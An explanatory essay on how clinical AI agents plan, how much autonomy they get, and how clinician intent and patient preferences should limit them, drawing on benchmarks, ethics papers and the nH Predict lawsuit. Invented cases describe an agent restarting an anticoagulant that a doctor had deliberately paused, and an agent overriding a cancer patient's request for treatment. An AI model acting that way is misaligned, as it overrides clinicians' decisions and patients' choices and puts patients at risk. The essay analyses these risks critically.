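# Clinician Intent and Patient Preferences as Limits on Planning by Medical AI Agents

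## What a clinical AI agent is and how it makes a plan

A clinical agent is an AI system that pursues a clinical goal over several steps, using tools such as the patient's record. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, connected to hospital software. The central piece of that software is the electronic health record (EHR), which holds a patient's data and lets clinicians order tests, drugs and referrals. Given a goal, the agent produces a plan, which is an ordered set of steps, with conditions attached, that should lead to the goal.

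Such a plan can be medically sound and still be wrong in a particular case. The clinician may have left something undone on purpose, or the patient may not want the treatment that a guideline favours. Companies are now trying agents out on real work, so it has become a practical question how far the clinician's intent and the patient's preferences should limit an agent's plans. Landi (2026) reported in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that health companies are using agents that navigate EHRs and insurers' websites for referrals and prior authorizations (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment). This is more office work than medicine, which is typical of the field so far. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, found that early deployments were concentrated in administrative tasks and that most of the products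 they catalogued had no peer-reviewed evaluation.

### How an agent differs from an alert or a risk score

Hospitals have long used software to support decisions. An alert follows a fixed rule, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. A risk score turns facts about a patient into a number. The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, for example, adds up points for age, sex, heart failure, diabetes and a few other conditions to estimate the risk of stroke in someone with an irregular heartbeat. In both cases the software does nothing further, and the clinician decides what to do next.

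An agent carries out a series of steps toward a goal. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to optimize a patient's anticoagulation (treatment with drugs that slow blood clotting). It can retrieve the guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule, work that previously required several separate systems or a person going through the steps by hand. *Artificial intelligence in nutritional oncology* draws the same contrast with a cancer patient's diet. A conventional model answers whether the patient is malnourished, whereas an agent is given the goal of keeping the patient well nourished throughout treatment and must work out what to measure and what to change.

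In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), Baydili, Tasci and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that plan towards an explicit goal, keep track of context, select tools or actions, evaluate the results and adapt their next steps. Using tools is therefore not enough to make a program an agent. The glossary in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* defines an agent as a model together with its tools, permissions, configuration and objectives. This matters for control because two hospitals could run the same model and have different agents, if one lets it place orders and the other only lets it read.

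AI agents still use older clinical tools. An agent that needs to estimate stroke risk does best to call a validated calculator instead of working out the number in text. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers on clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA models. Arithmetic errors are therefore largely fixable. It is harder to tell whether the agent chose the right calculation, especially for a clinician who sees only the final result, which may depend on dozens or even thousands of separate model outputs.

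### The planning loop

Dinc and Ardic use the example of an instruction to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. Suppose the patient is the one they describe elsewhere in the article, a 72-year-old with chest pain, raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and an inconclusive heart tracing.

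The agent first breaks the goal, "evaluate", into smaller questions: whether the heart muscle is being damaged now, whether a blocked artery is the cause, and whether something else explains the patient's condition. Dinc and Ardic name a clot in the lungs and a tear in the aorta as the alternatives to consider. Each question needs its own evidence, and some are more urgent than others.

Next the agent reads the record, but it sees only what its searches return. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a working EHR on 100 tasks drawn from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. It defines the full record as a state *s* that the agent cannot see. At each turn *t*, the agent chooses an action *aₜ* based on its instruction and its observations so far, *o₁* to *oₜ₋₁*. If no search returns an allergy recorded in an old note, the agent cannot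 take that allergy into account in its plan. A search returns a new observation and leaves the record unchanged, while an order changes the record, so that *sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)*, where *T* is the rule by which the EHR updates. Tasks took 27 such calls on average.

After reading the patient's record, the agent looks for missing information, such as the patient's cardiac history or a measurement of D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, and chooses tests accordingly. The order of the tests also matters, because an invasive procedure can be much harder on the patient than a blood test.

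Dinc and Ardic note that more advanced planning systems generate conditional plans, which set out a response to each of several possible results. If a second troponin comes back higher, the plan leads towards a cardiologist and treatment for a blocked artery. If it stays flat and the D-dimer is high, the next step may be a scan of the lungs. If there are signs of a torn aorta, imaging the aorta would come first, because the blood thinners that help in a heart attack can be disastrous for a patient with a tear.

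Finally, the agent uses each result to revise the remaining steps of its plan. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, define planning as the capacity to create, maintain and revise a task structure. Revision can correct an early mistake, but only if a later result exposes it. Baydili and colleagues warn that an early error, such as retrieving the wrong data or settling too soon on one explanation, can carry through every step that follows.

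This loop already works well in simulation. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested an agent named MIRA on emergency department cases drawn from real hospital records, inside a sealed-off copy of an EHR. MIRA questioned a simulated patient by chat and had 11 tools, with more than 85,000 options in total, for ordering tests, prescribing drugs, scheduling operations and arranging admissions. For appendicitis, it typically went from history to examination, blood tests and imaging, then to medication, a request for surgery and admission. It diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions.

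Results were weaker on PhysicianBench, where the best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. The models date from spring 2026, so the scores will have changed, but the pattern of failure will probably last longer. Treatment planning was the hardest kind of task. Liu and colleagues compared the two strongest models and found few outright wrong conclusions. Far more often, the agent was broadly right clinically but left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety caveat.

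Both studies score a plan against a medical standard: the discharge diagnosis, a guideline, or a physician-reviewed checklist. An agent could do well on all of these and still plan something that the clinician had ruled out or the patient would refuse.

### Four degrees of autonomy

How much of a plan an agent may carry out is a separate question from how it makes the plan. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) sort medical language models into four levels. At the first level, the system explains general facts, such as what an MRI scan is. At the second, it extracts and assembles data, such as a medication list from a discharge note. At the third, it gives advice about a particular patient, and at the fourth, it drafts an order and queues it for a clinician's approval. They treat anything beyond this as a future prospect, in which agents might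 carry out low-risk steps that a hospital has approved in advance.

For questions of intent and preference, it makes sense to merge the two lowest levels, since neither involves advice, and to list execution without approval separately. This gives the following degrees.

| Degree of autonomy | What the agent does | In the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Finds, assembles and explains facts, without advice | Lists the troponin results and any earlier heart disease |
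| Recommending | Advises a step for this patient and changes nothing in the EHR | Advises a lung scan |
| Drafting or acting under sign-off | Prepares a step, and carries it out only after a clinician explicitly approves it | Fills in the order for the scan and holds it until the doctor signs |
| Independent execution | Carries out a clinical step with no person approving it first | Places the order for the scan |

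In the first three rows a person still decides, and this is usually called decision support. Other scales divide the range differently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. The first two differ mainly in initiative. An assisted agent responds to explicit queries, while a cooperative one breaks up the task and calls tools unprompted. In both, a clinician reviews the output before anything happens to the patient, so the line between cooperative and fully autonomous roughly matches the table's line between sign-off and independent execution.

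Baydili and colleagues insist that drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order are different levels of agency, even though the two may be only one click apart on a screen. They are right, because an order that nobody has looked at can reach the patient before anyone knows it exists. The level of agency also depends on the step, not the product as a whole. Dinc and Ardic describe an agent that monitors patients after surgery. It may retrieve laboratory results and assess trends on its own, but must consult a clinician before it adjusts a dose or orders a scan.

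Sign-off protects the patient only as far as the person signing checks the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, weakens that protection. Ye and colleagues cite studies of decision support systems in which users accepted too many suggestions, or grew tired of alerts and ignored them.

### The case of Mrs. Lind

Mrs. Lind, an invented patient, is 82 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. These clots can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. An anticoagulant lowers that risk but makes bleeding more likely. Mrs. Lind recently had a stomach bleed, and her doctor has paused the anticoagulant until a specialist replies, but has not recorded why. The doctor now tells the hospital's clinical agent to "sort out her anticoagulation before discharge".

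The agent breaks the goal into the usual questions of whether she needs an anticoagulant, which one, at what dose and with what follow-up. It finds atrial fibrillation in her record and calls the CHA₂DS₂-VASc calculator. Being 75 or older counts for two points and being female for one, so she scores at least three even with no other illness, and at that level guidelines usually favour treatment. Her bleed is a reason for caution but doesn't rule out treatment, since many patients do go back on an anticoagulant after one. The agent then checks her current drugs and finds no anticoagulant. This looks just like a common hospital mistake, in which a medicine drops off the list during a stay, so the agent treats the missing drug as an oversight and plans to restart it.

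Every step of this follows standard textbook medicine. The agent's error was to mistake a decision for an omission. More searching would not reliably have prevented this, because a search cannot find a reason that nobody wrote down. The doctor's instruction also did not mention what Mrs. Lind wants. She may fear another bleed more than a stroke, or the reverse.

The amount of harm depends on how much autonomy the agent has. If the agent only recommends a restart, the doctor will probably remember the specialist and decline. If the agent drafts the order and adds it to a queue of twenty, a doctor in a hurry may sign it along with the rest. If the agent can carry out the order itself, Mrs. Lind could take the first dose before anyone who knows about the pause has seen the order.

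### The claim about aggressive planning

Dinc and Ardic warn that "overly aggressive or autonomous planning" risks conflict with clinician intent or patient preferences, and they take this to show the importance of transparency and controllability. They say designers therefore typically build the planning part of a medical agent to support collaborative decisions rather than to execute plans on its own.

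The worry is plausible, and Mrs. Lind's case shows one way it could come true. But her case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often agents overstep, and the article gives no such evidence either. It is a viewpoint, a journal article that argues a position. Dinc and Ardic state that they generated and analysed no primary datasets for it, and they describe their clinical examples as illustrative. They cite no source for the sentence about conflict or the one about typical design.

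The two sentences need different kinds of evidence. The first is a prediction about what happens when agents plan too much, and testing it requires studies of agents' plans. The second describes how developers now build agents, and the evidence on that is mixed. MIRA prescribed and scheduled without a doctor's approval, though only in a simulation. The agents in Xu and colleagues' map are all under human oversight, but they included only agents with oversight, so the map cannot show how common oversight is. About 59% of the 49 studies that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed did not implement treatment planning or prescription, so there are fairly few studies from which to judge what is typical.

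## Clinician intent: what an instruction asks for and what it leaves unsaid

Clinician intent is the goal, scope and reasons behind a clinician's instruction, including what the clinician is deliberately not doing. Mrs. Lind's doctor told the agent to "sort out her anticoagulation before discharge". Suppose the doctor wanted the agent to get the specialist's answer and make sure someone acts on it once Mrs. Lind is home. The goal is then a safe handover. The scope covers chasing a reply and arranging follow-up, but not choosing a treatment. The reasons are her recent stomach bleed and the fact that the specialist's advice hasn't arrived yet.

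An agent most needs to know the reason for an instruction when circumstances change. If the specialist replied an hour later that Mrs. Lind could restart the drug at once, the agent would need to know why the doctor had paused it to recognize that the pause had served its purpose.

### What intent is not

Restarting the drug or stopping it for good would each satisfy the doctor's literal words. The agent has only those words and the record to go on. A colleague on the ward would also know about the call to the specialist and would not expect a doctor to hand over such a decision in half a sentence, so they would rule out both options.

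A clinician's intent is what the clinician means to do, which may differ from what a guideline recommends. A guideline describes what usually benefits patients with a given condition, which is some evidence of what a sensible doctor wants. But doctors depart from guidelines, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes by mistake, so their intent can be wrong.

A clinician's habits are a closer guide, and developers can build an agent around them. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) describes a design for a decision-support agent in Australia that uses care plans confirmed by clinicians as the reference and steers the agent towards plans that differ from them as little as possible. Confirmed plans reflect local judgement that no guideline contains. Still, if Mrs. Lind's doctor restarts anticoagulants before discharge in nine cases out of ten, an agent that has learned this habit will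 get the plan wrong for Mrs. Lind, who is the exception.

Hospitals and insurers have their own aims, such as freeing beds or avoiding payment for care they consider unnecessary. These aims can be legitimate, but they are not the doctor's intent, and they can enter a plan through the way an organisation sets up its agent. Mrs. Lind's doctor mentioned discharge as a deadline, but an agent that a hospital had set up to shorten stays might treat it as the goal.

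### Where doctors record their intent

The most direct record of a clinician's intent is an indication, a reason attached to an order, such as "for atrial fibrillation". Later readers can use it to see what the drug is for and when the patient no longer needs it. EHR tools don't always include a field for one. In PhysicianBench, the EHR test described earlier, Liu and colleagues list a reason among the main fields for the tests and referrals an agent can order, but not for drugs. *CAREAgent* (2026) describes a system that attaches a rationale to every order it generates. Its sample order for aspirin gives the patient's coronary stent as the reason. A doctor can use this rationale to check the agent's reasoning, but it does not record the doctor's own. It also leaves out decisions against treatment, because there is no order to attach a reason to.

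Oncologists often record whether the intent of treatment is curative (to eliminate the disease) or palliative (to relieve symptoms and perhaps extend life). The same drug can serve either aim. Enduring severe side effects may be worthwhile for a chance of cure but makes little sense when the aim is comfort. An agent that reads the drug list without the treatment intent could therefore plan to continue treatment that the oncologist would stop.

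In a time-limited trial, doctors start a demanding treatment such as dialysis or mechanical ventilation for an agreed period, and decide beforehand what would count as improvement. If the notes mention the ventilator but not the agreement, an agent reading them on the last day will see an ongoing treatment and plan to continue it. In watchful waiting, the doctor monitors a condition, such as a slow-growing prostate cancer in an older man, and treats it only if it gets worse. This is even harder to recognise, because without a note explaining it, it looks the same as neglect.

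An agent may be unable to see a reason even when someone wrote it down. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* points out that privacy rules can leave the agent with a fragmented view of the record. AI scribes such as Heidi, which the same paper mentions, could preserve reasons that doctors say aloud but never type. Heidi transcribes consultations and team meetings and turns them into notes, so it would not capture a phone call in a corridor.

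### Why a deliberate omission looks like a gap in care

A deliberate omission is a step that a clinician has considered and decided not to take, temporarily or permanently. In the EHR, it can look the same as a step someone forgot. In an example run from Liu and colleagues, the agent searched the EHR for the patient's medication orders with the status "active". The same search for Mrs. Lind would return a list without an anticoagulant, whether her doctor had paused the drug or someone had dropped it by accident.

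FHIR, the standard through which major EHRs exchange data, has an "on hold" status with room for a reason, and a flag for marking that an order should not be carried out. The data format is therefore not the main obstacle, but these fields help only if the doctor uses them and the agent searches them. An "on hold" entry without a reason would tell the agent only that someone paused the drug, not whether the pause should continue.

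Other clues suggest that stopping Mrs. Lind's drug was a decision. It stopped around the time of her bleed, and a question to a specialist is still unanswered. A careful agent would ask the doctor whether the gap was intended. It can't ask about every missing drug without becoming a nuisance, and the question is most useful where a guideline clearly favours treatment but the record contains a plausible reason against it. Assuming that every gap is deliberate would be no safer, because medicines do get left off by mistake during hospital stays, and catching these omissions is one of the more useful things an agent could do.

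### What PhysicianBench tests

PhysicianBench, published in May 2026, is a good test of whether agents can carry out a clear clinical instruction. Its 100 tasks are based on written consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist read the patient's record and answered a primary care doctor's question. Liu and colleagues turned these consultations into tasks across 21 specialties, with 670 checkpoints in total, and had 11 physicians review them. An agent completes a task only if it gets every part right. On a single attempt, GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, the best open-weight model 19% and the weakest model 5%.

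Across the 12 models, about half of the failed checkpoints were failures of clinical reasoning, 19% were failures to carry out an action, 18% were documentation errors and 12% were failures to retrieve data. Most of these failures were plain clinical mistakes. In the run mentioned above, Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because the signal from the pituitary gland is weak. The agent decided from one raised hormone level that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased. It then recommended fludrocortisone, which would have been wrong under any interpretation of the doctor's intent, because she did not need the drug and it can raise blood pressure and lower potassium.

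Agents often wrote the correct action in their notes but never placed the order, an error that bears on intent. In the same case, the agent's plan named an urgent cardiology referral that the agent did not create, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. But the shortened instruction they print asks the agent to save a management plan, including referrals, to a file. A doctor who wrote that might want the referral sent, or might want to review a draft first. The agent cannot determine the intended scope from its medical knowledge.

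The benchmark's design mostly excludes such questions. Reviewers checked that each instruction had "a single correct interpretation", which makes grading fair but removes the difficulty that Mrs. Lind's agent faces. Some tasks may well have "do not treat" as the right answer, since one involves anticoagulation in low-risk atrial fibrillation, but the grounds there are medical and the agent can work them out. A hospital could therefore learn little from a perfect score about how an agent handles a decision whose reasons are missing from the record. Liu and colleagues list tests with simulated physicians and patients as future work, which could include an instruction that the agent has to clarify.

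### When clinicians disagree or the intent is out of date

A patient may have several clinicians whose intentions conflict. Mrs. Lind might have a cardiologist's letter recommending lifelong anticoagulation and a note from a stomach specialist advising four weeks without it. The agent should show both recommendations, with their dates and reasons, to whoever is responsible for that part of her care and let that person decide. It should not simply follow the newest note or the most senior author. Sometimes the dates or reasons resolve the conflict. If the cardiologist wrote before the bleed, for example, the letter does not address whether to pause anticoagulation because of it.

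An instruction can also remain in force after the reason for it has ended. Suppose the specialist replies on Friday evening that Mrs. Lind can restart the drug in a week, but the doctor who asked has gone off shift and the record still shows a pause. If the agent keeps to the pause indefinitely, it exposes her to a risk of stroke that the doctor never intended. But restarting the drug based on its own reading of the reply may misjudge what the doctor would do. It is better for the agent to tell the doctor now on duty that the specialist has replied. This works only if someone recorded that the pause depended on the reply, which is a practical reason to record an end date or a condition with every deliberate omission.

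### When the agent has grounds to think the clinician is wrong

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an invented case close to Mrs. Lind's. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease has sudden breathlessness, and a scan shows a small clot in an outer branch of the lung arteries. An AI system, whose recommendations are about as good as clinicians', advises full-dose anticoagulation. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The patient is stable and worries about bleeding because of bad experiences with anticoagulants. Guidelines give no definite recommendation for clots this small.

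Pozzi and colleagues reject three general rules for such conflicts. Some philosophers say doctors should defer to a system that is at least as reliable as they are, but Dr. Parker can see the patient's condition and hear the patient's worries, which the system cannot. Laws and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act, require that people be able to overrule an AI system but leave open when they should. A doctor who simply dismisses the recommendation may also miss a better option that neither side had proposed, such as a short course of anticoagulants. The third rule, from Kempt and Nagel, is to ask a second doctor, but that takes time, and the second doctor may favour yet another treatment.

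These objections vary in strength. Pozzi and colleagues cite a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, to show that overruling a machine can cause harm, and they acknowledge that documented medical cases are lacking. Their Dr. Parker example also gives weak support to their worry about delay, because the patient is stable and Dr. Parker already plans to wait and watch. A delay would still matter if the AI system turned out to be right.

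Their account of why disagreements arise is more useful. The doctor and the system may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or be trying to avoid different harms. In the example, one is trying to avoid a larger clot and the other a bleed. More facts can settle a disagreement about evidence, but a choice between two harms depends partly on what the patient wants. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure fits every disagreement. They add that agreement also needs scrutiny, because the doctor and the system can both be wrong.

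The system in their example only gives advice. An agent that can place orders also needs a rule for what it may do while the disagreement lasts. It helps to separate raising an objection from acting on it. Mrs. Lind's agent raises an objection if it tells the doctor that her stroke risk is high, that she is not taking an anticoagulant and that it can find no reason why. The doctor may then mention the specialist, or may realise that nobody has chased the reply. Either way, the missing information comes out. If the agent restarts the drug instead, it skips that exchange in a case where it is likely to be missing a fact.

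Greater accuracy does not remove this problem. MIRA diagnosed more cases correctly than physicians did, but it worked from information it could obtain, and the result does not show that an agent would know a colleague's unrecorded reasons. If the agent is right, a doctor who reads its objection can still change course, usually after a short delay.

An order drafted for sign-off falls somewhere in between, because a hurried doctor may sign it without noticing that it undoes an earlier decision. The draft should state plainly which decision it would reverse.

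### When an insurer's aims oppose the treating doctor's: the nH Predict dispute

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns a conflict between the care a treating doctor wants and the care an insurer will pay for. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. nH Predict is a prediction tool, not a clinical agent, but an agent that planned discharges around such estimates would raise the same issue.

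*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) sets out the allegations. Gene Lokken, 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Potter also reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline whatever the patient's doctor advised.

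The 90% covers only the denials that patients challenged, and those were probably weaker than the average denial, so people who quote it as the tool's error rate are misquoting it. Still, if the figures are right, very few patients had a wrong denial corrected.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict decides coverage and describes it as a care-planning tool. According to the company, its care coordinators can approve coverage but cannot deny it, and a physician reviews every case that might end in a denial. Even if that is so, the reviewing physician applies Medicare's coverage rules, such as the requirement that the patient need daily skilled care in a facility. Whether a patient meets those rules is a different question from what the treating doctor thinks would best help the patient recover.

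The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, left open whether nH Predict determines coverage. The order cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, the increase cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone.

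The families filed the suit in November 2023. A judge later dismissed several claims under state law but let the contract claims proceed, so the case now depends on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. The March order requires the company to hand over documents, but not the tool's source code, on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

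## Patient preferences: whose they are, how they are known and when they bind

A patient preference is what a patient wants from care, including how they weigh its benefits, risks and burdens. If the specialist replies that Mrs. Lind could reasonably restart the drug now or wait another month, medical knowledge alone will not settle the choice. Perhaps nobody has asked her what she wants, though she will live with the result, which could be another bleed or a stroke.

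### Five things that pass for a preference

Patients express preferences in forms that carry very different weight.

| Kind of preference | How Mrs. Lind might express it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Passing wish | After a bad night, she says she wants no more tablets | Very little, and someone should ask again later |
| Settled value | She has said for years that she dreads depending on others | It guides many decisions but does not pick a treatment |
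| Informed consent | She agrees to restart a particular drug after a doctor explains its risks and the alternatives | It permits that treatment only |
| Refusal | She understands her stroke risk and declines any anticoagulant | It rules the treatment out |
| Advance directive | She signs a document refusing resuscitation in case she later cannot decide | It applies once she can no longer decide, with a legal force that varies by country |

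An agent that works from the EHR can easily confuse these. A nurse's note that Mrs. Lind "declined anticoagulant" might record a considered refusal or one made on a bad morning. She presumably consented to the drug when she first took it, but her stomach bleed has since changed its risks, so the agent cannot treat the old consent as covering a restart. Her dread of dependence needs interpreting too. It seems to favour the anticoagulant, because strokes often disable people, but a second bleed could also leave her in need of care.

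Consent and refusal are valid only if the patient has capacity, which means being able to understand the relevant information, retain and weigh it, and communicate a choice. Capacity depends on the decision, so a man with mild dementia may be able to refuse a blood test but not to decide about heart surgery. An unwise choice does not prove that a patient lacks capacity.

In England, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors as if the patient had refused at the time. In Singapore, doctors deciding about resuscitation need not follow an advance care plan, a record of what someone would want in a future illness, but must consider the patient's best interests instead (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*). An agent would therefore need to know which country's law applies before it could treat such a document as binding.

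### Why a refusal binds and a demand does not

If Mrs. Lind has capacity and refuses the anticoagulant, nobody may give it to her, even if a stroke is the likely result. Respecting her refusal only requires other people to leave her body alone, and most legal systems consider medical treatment against a capable patient's will a form of assault. If she demands the drug and her doctor thinks it too dangerous so soon after a bleed, the doctor does not have to prescribe it, because the doctor would have to act and would remain responsible for the harm it may cause. Meeting a patient's demand may also use up a bed or a drug that another patient needs.

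Doctors can refuse some of a patient's demands, but they cannot simply ignore what the patient asks for. The English Court of Appeal considered this in 2005, when Leslie Burke, who had a degenerative brain disease, sought a guarantee that doctors would not withdraw tube feeding once he could no longer communicate. The court held that patients cannot insist on a treatment their doctor considers clinically wrong. It also said that a doctor who deliberately ended a mentally capable patient's life by stopping feeding, when the patient wanted to stay alive, would be guilty of murder.

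This asymmetry is little help in the more common situation where a doctor is willing to offer either of two treatments. Choosing one of them is not an improper demand, and the choice should normally be the patient's.

### Preference-sensitive decisions and silent misdiagnosis

A decision is preference-sensitive when two or more options are medically acceptable and the choice between them depends on what the patient values. Mrs. Lind faces such a decision if the specialist considers both an early and a late restart reasonable. Whether to set a broken hip is usually not preference-sensitive, because nearly everyone who is fit for the operation wants it.

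In a 2012 *BMJ* article, Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argued that doctors can misjudge what a patient cares about, just as they can misdiagnose a disease. They called this misdiagnosis of preferences silent because the operation goes to plan, nobody files an incident report, and the patient may never learn that there was another option. They cited a survey in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of the patients did.

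An agent trained on past treatment decisions would probably repeat these misjudgements, because an EHR records what patients received and seldom what they would have chosen. It would also reproduce differences between doctors. *The threshold model revisited* suggests that physicians act at different personal thresholds of risk, and that this partly explains why medical practice varies so much. Two patients like Mrs. Lind might get different plans because different doctors were on duty.

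The usual remedy is shared decision making. In the version described in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, the clinician first makes sure that the patient understands the illness, then asks what matters most to them and why. The clinician then presents the options with their risks and benefits, and they work out together which one fits. The order matters for AI because a program that starts with a ranked list of treatments skips the conversation about values.

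### McDougall's case for value-flexible AI

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall argued that fixed and hidden values in medical AI could bring back paternalism, with the computer in the place of the doctor who knows best. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended, and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. Many patients would rank them that way too, but some would give up months of life to avoid severe side effects. These patients can still object to the list, but only after it has shaped the discussion. McDougall wanted "value-flexible" AI, in which each patient's own values determine the ranking, and thought it could prompt doctors to discuss those values, which they often fail to do.

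Ezio Di Nucci replied the same year with three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* One, that Watson was machine learning and not AI, matters little now. Another was that machine learning is well suited to personalising care, so a later version of Watson could take patients' values into account better than an overworked oncologist. That is closer to McDougall's own proposal than to a rebuttal of it. The most serious was that Watson only gave advice, and the doctor and patient still made the decision. Di Nucci even worried that adding patients' values would make the advice opaque and "not purely medical".

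But even a ranking by survival depends on a judgement about what treatment is for, so it is not purely medical. Leaving out the patient's values would leave that judgement in place. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* makes a similar point about Watson's categories, since chemotherapy regimens can differ in how they trade longevity against comfort. Di Nucci's concern about opacity is better founded. If a program combines everything into one score, a doctor cannot tell whether a treatment ranks low because it works badly or because the program predicts that this patient would dislike it. A developer could avoid that by showing the expected outcomes separately from how the program weighs them.

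The distinction between advice and decisions also protects patients less when the program is an agent. Watson produced a list for an oncologist to read, but an agent can draft an order for the treatment it recommends, and the doctor may sign the order before anyone has spoken to the patient.

McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that the original argument had been about opportunities as well as risks. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) then proposed that measuring value-congruence, or whether patients' choices match their stated values, could show whether a program like Watson helps or harms autonomy. Researchers use this measure to study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that explain treatment options. IBM ended Watson for Oncology in 2022, according to *AI in Medicine* (2025), but the test would work just as well on a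 clinical agent's plans.

### Birch and colleagues on risk thresholds

Values also enter, less visibly, when software turns a probability into a recommendation. In a 2022 commentary, Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and two colleagues used the example of a program that estimates the chance of cancer from a mammogram. Someone has to choose the probability at which the program recommends further investigation. A low threshold sends more healthy women for biopsies, and a high one misses more cancers, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes a related decision, in which a 10% threshold for advanced surgery on a possibly malignant tumour means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a cancer.

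Birch and colleagues argue that no single threshold suits every patient. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes their alternative, in which patients fill in a short questionnaire before the scan. They might be asked whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than miss a cancerous one. The software then gives the doctor the probability of disease instead of a bare recommendation, and the doctor applies a threshold that fits the patient. The patient groups that Birch and colleagues consulted did not want software to make the decision without a doctor.

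Later research suggests that this attitude is common. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* reports a survey experiment in which people rated AI that diagnosed independently as riskier and less likely to give them personalised care. But frequent errors raised the perceived risk more than twice as much as independence did, so people could become more accepting as the systems improve.

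Turning patients' attitudes into numerical thresholds is harder than the proposal implies. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who dislikes treatment might have a threshold of 90% or higher. A woman with an 85% chance of cancer would then get no recommendation to investigate, and few people who dislike surgery would agree to that if someone explained it. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire's wording can influence the answers, and that some patients will have no preference, so the software still needs a sensible default.

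*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) argues that medical AI should not report only its most likely label. A 20% chance of something lethal can matter more than an 80% chance of something trivial. The problem is greater for a clinical agent, because its plan may depend on dozens of such judgements about when to scan, refer or restart a drug. If a language model makes them, a doctor or patient may have no explicit threshold to adjust.

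### The patient with pancreatic cancer

Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, imagine an agent that manages the care of a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer. Two lines of treatment have failed, and the patient clearly asks for aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. The agent concludes from the record that a third line would extend survival very little and cause considerable toxicity, notes that the patient is getting weaker, and recommends palliative care. Bisson and colleagues judge that the agent has put minimising risk ahead of the patient's autonomy.

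In their alternative ending, the agent gives the chemotherapy, and the patient suffers severe side effects, declines quickly and dies. They write that this version respects autonomy but fails the duties to do good and to avoid harm.

Because the patient is requesting treatment rather than refusing it, no doctor has to provide it if it would be clinically wrong. But even a minimal benefit counts. If a reasonable oncologist would offer third-line treatment to a patient this ill, the decision is preference-sensitive and the patient's wish should carry great weight. Otherwise, the wish does not oblige a doctor to provide it. The story does not include enough detail to tell whether a reasonable oncologist would offer it, and an agent should not decide that alone.

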